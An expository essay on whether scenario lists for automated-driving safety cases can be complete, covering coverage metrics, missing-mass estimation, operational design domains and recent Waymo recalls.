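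Glasmacher and colleagues state the opposite of each subclaim and look for evidence against it, rather than trying to prove the subclaim directly. For layer 4, the opposite claim is that the base scenarios are incompletely defined. Evidence against it can come from reasoning, if the ontology generates every meaningful combination of properties, or from data, if every moment of real traffic fits some base scenario. They note that reasoning can identify plausible scenarios missing from the data, but that finding unforeseen ones requires outside input.

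They used inD, a dataset of 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban intersections. They wrote rules for recognising each type of base scenario and applied them to all the recordings. This identified 59,253 base scenarios, more than four per trajectory, and left no second unassigned. They concluded that the base scenarios were complete for this dataset at this level of abstraction. The number of new types also levelled off as they processed more data.

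The trial is more informative than an expert's assurance that nothing is missing, because a single unassigned second would have exposed a gap. But finding no such second is evidence against the counter-hypothesis only at those four intersections, and Glasmacher and colleagues describe the data as "far away from completeness" for any reasonable operational design domain.

They also assumed a generic system that responds only to the movements of other objects, and they excluded perception. If the shuttle failed to recognise a white van at a certain angle of the sun, that could not have counted as a gap, because the van's trajectory is ordinary.

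A less obvious weakness is that a second of the recording counts as assigned if at least one base scenario fits it. If the shuttle follows a car past a fallen crate, "following a car" fits every second, so the crate does not affect the result.

### The price of coarse classes

Any list can pass such a trial if it includes a class called "anything else". Glasmacher and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the rules for recognising a class be positive, meaning that they define the class by what it contains. Dividing objects into vehicles and non-vehicles would break the requirement, because every unknown object would count as a non-vehicle. They would allow this division only with proof that the system needs no finer distinction.

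Adding a catch-all class, "anything else", makes the list complete but does not make the shuttle safer, as the formula for the failure probability per scenario shows. In the earlier example, unlisted encounters contributed 0.00005 to the total. With the catch-all, the missing mass drops to zero, but the new class covers the same encounters and the same failures, so it contributes the same 0.00005. The difficulty moves from completeness to representativeness, because no set of tests can represent a class whose members have nothing in common except that nobody listed them.

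Broad classes have the same effect to a lesser degree. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) searched the highD motorway recordings for ten classes of scenario, including cut-ins, overtaking and slower vehicles ahead, treating each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. By one of their metrics, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, the ten classes covered about 75%. Adding the class "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) would raise this to 100%. Replacing all ten with two classes, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would also give 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that such a list could miss the trajectory of a road user who matters.

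Another of their metrics addresses the problem of the crate by counting nearby road users instead of moments. A vehicle counts as covered only if it has a main part in some scenario. The ten classes covered every vehicle directly ahead in the same lane within 10 metres, but coverage was substantially lower with other lanes included. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any of the ten classes. Even this metric can count only the objects in the recordings, and de Gelder and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work.

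Finer classes bring the opposite problem. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 five-minute runs of city traffic. They treated every vehicle in turn as the test vehicle, which gave them 1,104 hours of driving, and cut this into 113,767 segments. They then sorted the segments into classes in several different ways and calculated how many of the possible classes had occurred.

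| Features that define the classes | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Moving objects | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and moving objects | 48% |
| All of these together | 26% |

A developer could truthfully report 100% or 26% coverage from the same driving, depending on how finely scenarios are classified. In the finest classification, 3,702 classes never occurred, too many for Schallau and colleagues to examine one by one. Some may be impossible, since the method only calculates an upper limit on the number of classes, while others may be rare. Overtaking never coincided with a red light, for example, and the score doesn't show whether it could.

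The right level of detail for scenario classes depends on the vehicle. Two situations can safely share a class if the vehicle handles them alike. For a camera system that uses machine learning, engineers usually find out which situations it handles alike by testing, after they have chosen the classes.

### What scenario generators leave out

Computer programs that generate scenarios give some idea of how well people fill in these schemes in practice. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios. They considered it infeasible to confirm that a generator covers everything, but a single missing element shows that it doesn't, so they looked for omissions in the approaches that addressed all five layers of an earlier version of the layer model. They found omissions in every one of these approaches. No automated approach covered all of a set of everyday elements that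 included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow.

The layer model has obvious places for gravel and snow, so these omissions do not refute it. Some things may have been left out only because the simulation software could not display them. The reviewers found the omissions from their own knowledge, so a developer with the same knowledge could add what was missing. However, Birkemeyer and colleagues doubt that expert work can scale to the number of scenarios needed. Omissions that neither the developer nor the reviewer would think of are more worrying, and a review of this kind cannot count them.

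Birkemeyer and colleagues think that generated scenarios can cover a bounded operational design domain (ODD). Narrowing the ODD also shortens the list. But Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, knew of no method for defining an ODD completely, so it is easier to cover an ODD's written description than the streets it describes.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy of 95 types of conflict from a large study of human drivers. It trains a small model to recognise these conflicts from data that the vehicle's perception system has already computed. This makes coverage much cheaper to measure, because a developer can check large amounts of driving without paying people to label it. However, a type of conflict peculiar to driverless cars would have no entry in the taxonomy unless it resembled a human one. *Assessing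 the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes a similar objection to lists of expert-defined tags, which cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes. It analyses clusters of traffic scenarios instead, and treats completeness as a statistical question of how much data is enough.

### Endless scenarios, limited causes

Another reply is that scenarios are endless but the factors that make them dangerous are finite. This is the idea behind criticality analysis, which Neurohr and colleagues set out in 2021 and ISO 34502 describes in an annex. Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if a situation continues. Engineers can measure aspects of it, for instance by how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid a collision. They then look for criticality phenomena, which are factors or combinations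 of factors associated with higher criticality. For example, drivers may have to brake hard near a kindergarten at pick-up time because children can behave unpredictably. The analysis should produce a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios and an argument that it covers the operational domain.

The idea has considerable merit because different objects can endanger the shuttle in much the same way. A crate, a mattress and a lost wheel are all solid obstacles that become visible late, and engineers who have listed that factor don't need to think of the mattress specifically. Whatever is lying in the road, whether the shuttle can stop in time depends on a few quantities, mainly distance, speed, reaction time and grip.

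The catalogue can still become very large, because factors combine. Thirty factors, each present or absent, form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion combinations in all. To keep the catalogue manageable, engineers must assume that serious danger rarely requires more than two or three factors at once. That may be true of most crashes, but it needs separate evidence. Recordings are also least likely to contain the combinations that matter most for achieving a very low crash rate.

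Experts may also overlook a factor, and a rare one will not show up as a statistical association. The analysis deliberately looks for factors that matter for driving regardless of how the automated system works, so it may miss the lorry carrying traffic lights. That lorry poses no special danger to human drivers, so recordings of human traffic would give no reason to list it.

The system-based analysis that ISO 34502 requires alongside the scenario-based one is the natural place to catch such cases. The standard also includes an annex on deriving scenarios from physical principles. Physics limits how glare, rain or reflections can degrade a sensor's signal, but it does not similarly limit how a trained network can misread a clear signal, such as the image of a traffic light from the camera behind the lorry.

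## Estimating how much a list leaves out

Data can sometimes be used to estimate how much a list leaves out, because if the list has large gaps, scenarios that don't fit it will keep appearing in the data. A list derived from an ontology or a catalogue of causes provides no such estimate. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a forest and want to estimate how many species they have missed, and software testers have borrowed the ecologists' methods.

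### Ruling out one class

Suppose an event happens in a share *p* of scenarios, and the scenarios are independent of each other. The chance that it stays away from one scenario is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it stays away from *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule the event out with 95% confidence, engineers need enough clean scenarios to push this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

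The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 scenarios. Conversely, *n* clean scenarios rule out events with a probability above about 3/*n*. The earlier figures of three million failure-free tests and 275 million miles without a death come from this rule.

To check a list, the engineers can define the event as "a scenario that fits no class on the list" instead of as a failure. They freeze the list, record 2,995 fresh scenarios on the shuttle's route and try to assign each one to a class. If all of them fit, the missing mass is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, however many unlisted classes there are. If exactly one doesn't fit, the limit rises to about 0.0016. The engineers need to freeze the list first because a list they write from a set of recordings will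 fit those recordings.

### The coupon collector's method

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rule for when to stop looking for new classes of scenario. The search resembles the coupon collector's problem in mathematics, in which someone buys football stickers at random until their album is full.

The engineers count how often each known class occurs in their recordings. They then add a hypothetical unseen class, give it a probability such as one in a thousand, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. A computer draws classes at random with these probabilities until every class has come up, and repeats this many times. The target is the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. If the engineers have recorded more scenarios than that and no new class has turned up,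 they conclude with 95% confidence that no class that common is missing.

For two invented motorway distributions, with 15 and 45 classes, the target was 2,991 and 3,001 scenarios, nearly equal to 3/*p*. For an invented city distribution with 30 classes, it was 46,007. Half of the city classes had probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and most of the draws were needed for those classes to appear.

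In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg and colleagues applied the method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenarios into classes by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They built catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 classes and calculated the target for a hypothetical new class at three frequencies. The last row of the table gives the exact version of the 3/*p* rule for comparison.

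| Known classes | New class at 1 in 1,000 | New class at 1 in 10,000 | New class at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| 3/*p* rule | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The researchers calculated that precise results would have taken trillions of simulation runs, so they capped the number at 100,000 and describe the figures as approximations. Three of the figures are slightly lower than the rule's, which suggests simulation error, because drawing every class can't take fewer draws than drawing the new one.

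In the first column, the target rises ninefold between 64 and 253 classes. Roßberg and colleagues think this contradicts Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of known classes makes no difference. But the invented city shows the same effect. A finer catalogue has more rare classes, and the simulation has to run until all of them have appeared.

The engineers have already seen the known classes, so the time it would take to see them all again has little to do with whether the list is complete. A new class that occurs in one in a thousand scenarios would have had a 95% chance of turning up within 2,995 scenarios, whether the list had 64 classes or 253.

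A more serious problem is that the network cannot identify a new class, because it assigns each scenario to the nearest class in the catalogue, even if the scenario is unlike anything in the recordings. Hauer and colleagues noticed a similar problem in an American dataset whose makers had defined six classes by hand and sorted everything into them, which prevented the discovery of new ones.

### Many rare classes at once

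The coupon collector's method assumes that only one class is missing. Suppose instead that the shuttle's route has a thousand unlisted classes, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they make up one in a thousand scenarios. In 3,000 recorded scenarios, the engineers can expect to see about three of these classes, which they add to the list. They then conclude, correctly, that no class as common as one in a thousand is missing. But about 997 classes are still missing, and the missing mass has fallen only from 0.001 to about 0.000997.

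The gap can be much larger. With 100,000 such classes, the engineers would find about 300 in 3,000 scenarios. Their conclusion would still be correct, even though almost 10% of scenarios would belong to classes they had never seen.

The limit of 3/*n* applies to a single class that the engineers specify in advance. To cover *k* possible classes at once with 95% confidence, the usual correction replaces 3/*n* with ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*, which is 9.9/*n* for a thousand classes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) tries to improve on this correction. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a limit of the same form, and another for cases where the number of possible classes is unknown or infinite. Both papers limit the probability of each unseen class, but the sum of those probabilities matters more for the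 coverage argument.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the total probability of the classes missing from a sample by dividing the number of classes that appear exactly once by the number of observations. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers record 10,000 scenarios. Most classes appear hundreds of times, but ten appear only once, including the fallen crate, the brass band and the lorry carrying traffic lights. The estimated missing mass is 10/10,000, so the next scenario has about a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a class the engineers have never recorded.

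To see why this works, take one scenario out of the sample and ask whether its class appears among the other 9,999. If the class is a singleton, it doesn't, so the scenario would have been a surprise. Repeating this for each scenario gives ten surprises in 10,000. More generally, a class with probability *p* is a singleton with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the class's share of all scenarios multiplied by the chance that it has not appeared in *n* − 1 observations. The sum over all classes is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations.

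The estimate therefore applies to a sample one observation smaller than the real one, so it is slightly too high on average. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) show that this bias is at most 2/(*n* + 1), or about 0.0002 for the shuttle. Chance can cause a larger error. If the expected number of singletons were 17, the engineers would still find ten or fewer about one time in 20, so the missing mass could plausibly be 0.0017.

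The guarantees that hold for every distribution are much weaker. Lee and Böhme cite a result by McAllester and Schapire that, with high probability, the error is at most of the order of 1/√*n*. For 10,000 scenarios that bound is around 0.01, ten times the estimate. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about a million scenarios. Lee and Böhme also developed a search procedure that finds better estimators for a given sample, but the mean squared error of these estimators is still about 80% of Good-Turing's.

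Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage for every possible distribution. They constructed pairs of distributions whose probabilities fall off quickly and which differ only in how they divide some of the rare classes. Both distributions in a pair can produce the same sample, but the missing mass is 40% larger under one than under the other, so no calculation from the sample could give the right answer for both.

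An error of 40% would often be tolerable in a safety case. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that a precise estimate always relies on some assumption about the distribution. Good-Turing does become accurate in percentage terms when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare classes together make up a substantial share of the total. This is fortunate, because a list of scenarios is least trustworthy when the tail is heavy.

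### Species of program behaviour

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Böhme treated each path that an input takes through the code as a species. In one test of a widely used image library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

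The fuzzer had found no crashes. Böhme counts an input that crashes the library as a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Testers who find no crashes can therefore report this limit as well as the hours they spent testing.

Estimating how many species remain unseen is harder than estimating their total probability. Very rare species add to the count but add almost nothing to the total probability, and a sample contains little information about them. Böhme used a formula from ecology that needs only the number of species seen once and the number seen twice. After 12 hours, the formula implied that about 1,430 paths were undiscovered, but the fuzzer found only about 450 more in the rest of the week. After 24 hours, it implied about 110, but the fuzzer went on to find about 300.

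These methods suit fuzzing far better than driving. A fuzzer can run a hundred million tests in a day, and software records exactly which path each input took, so nobody has to judge whether two inputs belong to the same class. But Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and its samples aren't independent because it concentrates on inputs that have taken new paths. Ten minutes into the example, the extrapolated coverage for five minutes later was 72% of the code, and the actual coverage was 83%. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme still found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision.

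### Koopman's heavy tail

When engineers find an unlisted scenario, they can fix the problem it reveals, but this may make the vehicle only a little safer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, shows this with simple arithmetic in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop.

Two vehicles might each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both companies drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they find. The first company meets each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. The second company also meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different, so it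 has fixed only 1% of the kinds and its vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

A developer can tell these situations apart by counting singletons, the kinds of problem that have occurred exactly once. The first company should find none, since it meets every kind several times. The second should find about 990, and dividing that by a billion miles gives an estimated rate of one new kind of problem per 1.01 million miles. If most of the problems in a test log have occurred only once, fixing them has probably done little to reduce the overall rate of problems.

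*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the same reasoning to the procedure in ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests the vehicle is ready.

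The arithmetic assumes that each repair removes exactly one kind of surprise, but a shuttle that learns to stop for a crate may well stop for a mattress too. If each of the second company's 1,000 repairs also prevented 50 other kinds of surprise, the vehicle would meet a surprise only every two million miles. Repairs can also fail. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses.

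Whether real traffic has such a tail is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The later essay treats a heavy tail as the expected case and suggests that it may be impractical to catch enough rare events for vehicles to handle everything without human help. Waymo's low crash rates show that a vehicle can have few crashes of the common kinds even if nobody has listed every rare situation, but they are weaker evidence about the very rare events in Koopman's argument.

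### Harm, classes and samples

Missing mass measures only how often unlisted scenarios occur. The harm they do also depends on how often the shuttle fails in them and how severe those failures are. Koopman stresses that even a rare event can matter a great deal if it kills someone.

Without evidence about that failure rate, the engineers have to get the missing mass below the risk limit. For a limit of one in a million, they need three million fresh scenarios, all of them already on the list. If that many scenarios came from the shuttle's own operation, they could count its failures instead. Estimating the missing mass is more useful before launch, when recordings of human drivers can supply the scenarios, and when the engineers have separate evidence that the shuttle copes with most things it doesn't recognise.

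The estimate also depends on how the engineers define the classes. Merging the ten singletons into a catch-all class would reduce the estimate to zero. Separating cars by model and colour would make almost every scenario a singleton and bring the estimate close to 1. De Gelder and colleagues used ten classes for the highD recordings. Roßberg and colleagues used as many as 253 and say they have no reliable measure for choosing the number.

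Small details can decide whether two scenarios belong in the same class. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the vehicle must wait until the worker turns it around. A list with entries for stop signs and pedestrians would appear to cover both situations.

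Finally, the samples must be independent and come from the operational profile. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. This helps to train a network, but their class frequencies do not match those of a real motorway.

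Scenarios recorded close together also have a lot in common. The shuttle's engineers might have 10,000 scenarios from June, but they all come from the same 30 days. For anything that depends on the day's weather, the sample size is closer to 30 than to 10,000. If none of those days had fog, the 3/*n* rule lets the engineers rule out only fog that occurs on more than about one day in ten, and only for days like those in June.

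## Restricting where a system operates

The usual reply to worries about unlisted scenarios is that the developer should restrict the conditions in which the system operates. If recordings from June cannot rule out fog, for example, the shuttle's operator can keep it indoors whenever fog is forecast. A shuttle with a narrow operational design domain (ODD) will meet fewer kinds of situation than a car that can go anywhere, so its engineers have a better chance of listing them.

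Regulators approve operational design domains (ODDs). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a submission to the California Public Utilities Commission, refers to an ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. The approval allowed Waymo's driverless taxis into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. ODDs tend to grow as a company expands, so a scenario list that was adequate for the old ODD may not cover the new one.

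### What a narrow domain assumes

The engineers define an operational design domain (ODD) and list the scenarios in it. They then argue that the shuttle is safe because it does well in those scenarios and never operates outside the ODD. This argument works only if somebody can specify the ODD's boundary, if the shuttle or its operator can tell when it is outside, and if the ODD is a closed world, meaning that all its scenarios can be listed. Developers rarely defend these assumptions separately.

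Some boundaries are easy to specify, such as a list of permitted streets. A boundary such as "no heavy rain" is harder, because it needs a threshold and a way to measure the rain. Other boundaries change over time, as when a road crew closes a lane for the night.

The third assumption is the least plausible. The crate in the earlier example fell off a lorry on the shuttle's route, and it could have done so at noon on a dry day. Limits on place, time, weather or speed don't keep crates off the road, although a speed limit gives the shuttle more time to stop.

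Narrowing the ODD can still reduce the risk considerably. In the earlier example, the listed classes contributed about 0.000001 to the failure probability per scenario, and the unlisted ones 0.00005. Suppose the operator drops a street with a busy market, which removes four fifths of the missing mass. The unlisted part falls to 0.00001, but the total must also include failures outside the ODD. If the shuttle leaves the ODD in one in 10,000 encounters, misses one in ten of these exits, and fails in a fifth of the cases it misses, this adds 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.000002, assuming it always handles detected exits safely. The total is about 0.000013, a quarter of what it was, but still 13 times a limit of one in a million. If the shuttle missed half of its exits, they would contribute 0.00001, as much as everything unlisted inside the ODD.

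### Koopman and Widen on self-enforced limits

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that removing the driver changes what "safe" has to mean. A British defence standard limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment", and UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, adopted nearly the same wording. That limit makes sense when a person is responsible for enforcing it, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. Without that person, the vehicle itself must refuse to start a trip outside its operational design domain (ODD), notice when conditions change on the way, and respond reasonably. A safety case that covers only behaviour inside the ODD leaves out these tasks.

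Detecting that a system has left its intended operating conditions is often harder than responding. Engineers can at least foresee a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. Koopman and Widen are more concerned about features of the world that matter for safety but that a machine-learning system never learned to represent. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person. It might treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic rather than a sign to keep out. In such cases the vehicle has left the conditions its designers planned for, and its own data may not show this.

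Stopping, the obvious fallback, has its own risks. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which interfered with its work. Some vehicles had stopped to avoid a crash and were then in the way of emergency crews. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded several robotaxis together on a street unconnected with the event. Because the vehicles all had the same fallback, one cause could trigger it across a fleet.

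Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. A conventional limit on overall risk would usually be one of them. Another might require a vehicle to leave the travel lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whether or not the software predicts a collision. Their definition of a safety case deliberately omits the restriction to a defined environment, although a safety case could still make human operators responsible for enforcing the ODD. They also want constraints on who bears the risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, an outcome many people would reject despite the lower total.

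The point about enforcement is convincing, and it applies to any driverless vehicle with an operational design domain (ODD). The demand for acceptable safety "regardless of the real-world environment" is less strict than it sounds, because Koopman and Widen ask only for a reasonable response outside the ODD, not necessarily normal service.

Koopman and Widen's proposal helps less with completeness. Their new definition requires a "comprehensive set of safety constraints", so a reviewer must now ask whether the list of constraints is complete instead of the list of scenarios. They accept that designers cannot assess every risk in advance, partly because courts have yet to decide some of the relevant law, so they make feedback from the field part of safety engineering. A constraint does apply to more situations than a scenario. For example, "Stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm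 out" applies on every street and in all weathers. But the vehicle still has to recognise the bus, and its software has to rank that constraint correctly against others.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's large fleet tested these assumptions in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 the company offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Its ODD could include freeways, but its vehicles still had to stay out of lanes that road crews had closed.

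*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes how Waymo vehicles entered construction zones in the spring. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April, vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had new software.

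Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The California DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers present, which had continued after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. It also cited a Waymo vehicle that appeared to try to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them.

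Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

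A rule that allows a vehicle on freeways except in closed lanes is easy to write but much harder to follow, because road crews change which lanes are closed with cones and signs, sometimes overnight, and the vehicle has to detect the closures with its own sensors. Waymo can load planned closures into its systems beforehand, and the June remedy included operational changes of this kind, but they don't help with unannounced closures.

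A system must also stay within the boundary once it has recognised it. NHTSA records two possible causes for the May events. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A different recall shows the second problem more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo vehicle on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not get through, and slow down without stopping.

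Waymo's interim remedy for both floods and closed lanes was to shrink the ODD. It added weather restrictions and updated its maps in April, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the flood recall, and it took its vehicles off freeways in November. The freeway restriction is very reliable, since a vehicle that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, and the route planner can enforce the restriction using the map, without the vehicle having to perceive anything. A weather restriction is somewhat less reliable because it depends on forecasts and measurements. A restriction that excludes only closed lanes is the least reliable because the vehicle would have to recognize them using the same perception and judgement that are in doubt.

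A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Some passengers who would have taken the freeway will now ride on city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions. Waymo would have to supply figures to show whether this makes the average trip safer or more dangerous.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the vehicles reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. Waymo can test the first two, but no set of tests can represent "other roadway hazards" because it is a catch-all.

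### School buses and hand signals

Unlike the freeway incidents, which happened at a boundary, Waymo's trouble with school buses happened well inside its ODD. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers had plainly thought of this kind of scenario, since the software already had rules for it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. The software also had features to keep the vehicle from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the way of the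 bus or another priority vehicle. The vehicle then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Each requirement was reasonable, and a reviewer checking a list of scenarios would have found school buses on it. The failure occurred because a change to a third part of the software exposed a conflict between two requirements. Of the five premises, stability failed, because the tests of the old software no longer described the new one, and any tests of the new software did not represent the cases in which the conflict arose. Completeness was not the main problem. Narrowing the ODD would have helped only if Waymo had kept its vehicles away from school buses, for example by not driving when children travel to and from school.

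Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had corrected software by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. School officials in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

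The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the start of the query. If, for illustration, 40% of the incidents happened in those two months and 60% in the following eight months of school, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20% of the total to 7.5%, a drop of more than 60%, even though most incidents came after the fix. Fleet size and miles driven would also matter. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That would be consistent with later improvements, though a citation requires somebody to have seen and reported the violation.

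Incidents continued after 17 November 2025, so the fix did not eliminate the behaviour. Either it was incomplete, or vehicles were also passing school buses for other reasons, and the purpose of the query is to find out which. A safety case therefore cannot treat a class of scenarios as safe just because engineers have found and repaired one cause of failure in it. Engineers would need a sample of school-bus encounters gathered after the repair to estimate the new failure rate.

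The second November 2026 recall concerned manual traffic control, where a police officer directs vehicles by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. A human driver told to wait would normally keep waiting if a lorry passed in front of the officer. Any competent list of scenarios would include "officer directs traffic", but a test of it would probably have the officer standing in plain sight, and Waymo's tests may well have lacked a case where the officer is temporarily hidden.

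### Incomplete lists and overall risk

These recalls are strong evidence that a restricted ODD is not a closed world, but much weaker evidence that Waymo's vehicles are dangerous on average. Both Waymo's own figures and the independent study mentioned earlier show far fewer crashes than for human drivers.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. It has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, which would be about 23 million miles in that time, or roughly one incident per 2 million miles. If every incident had ended in a crash, Waymo's crash rate would have risen by about 0.5 per million miles, from the 1.28 that the independent study found to about 1.8. That is still less than half of the study's 4.06 for human drivers.

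However, counting crashes treats them all as equally bad, and a car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. Averaging over all miles also hides that freeway workers, a small group, would bear most of this risk. The statistics are weakest for very severe events. At the 2013 American death rate, ordinary traffic would produce only about three deaths over the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026, too few for a precise comparison. Koopman and Widen add that a fair human baseline is difficult to find.

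They also point out that NHTSA has historically looked for a specific behaviour or design defect that it can link to a pattern of losses, rather than judging vehicles by their net effect on safety. The California DMV similarly restricted freeway driving because of what the vehicles did around construction zones. A regulator can accept Waymo's averages and still take this view, just as a long record without accidents would not excuse a human driver who repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

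A vehicle can have a low crash rate even if its scenario list is incomplete, provided that the missing situations are rare or that it usually copes with them. Completing the list does not guarantee a low crash rate either, because the vehicle may often fail in the listed situations. An incomplete list therefore undermines the inference from test results to low risk in service, but does not show whether the risk is low.

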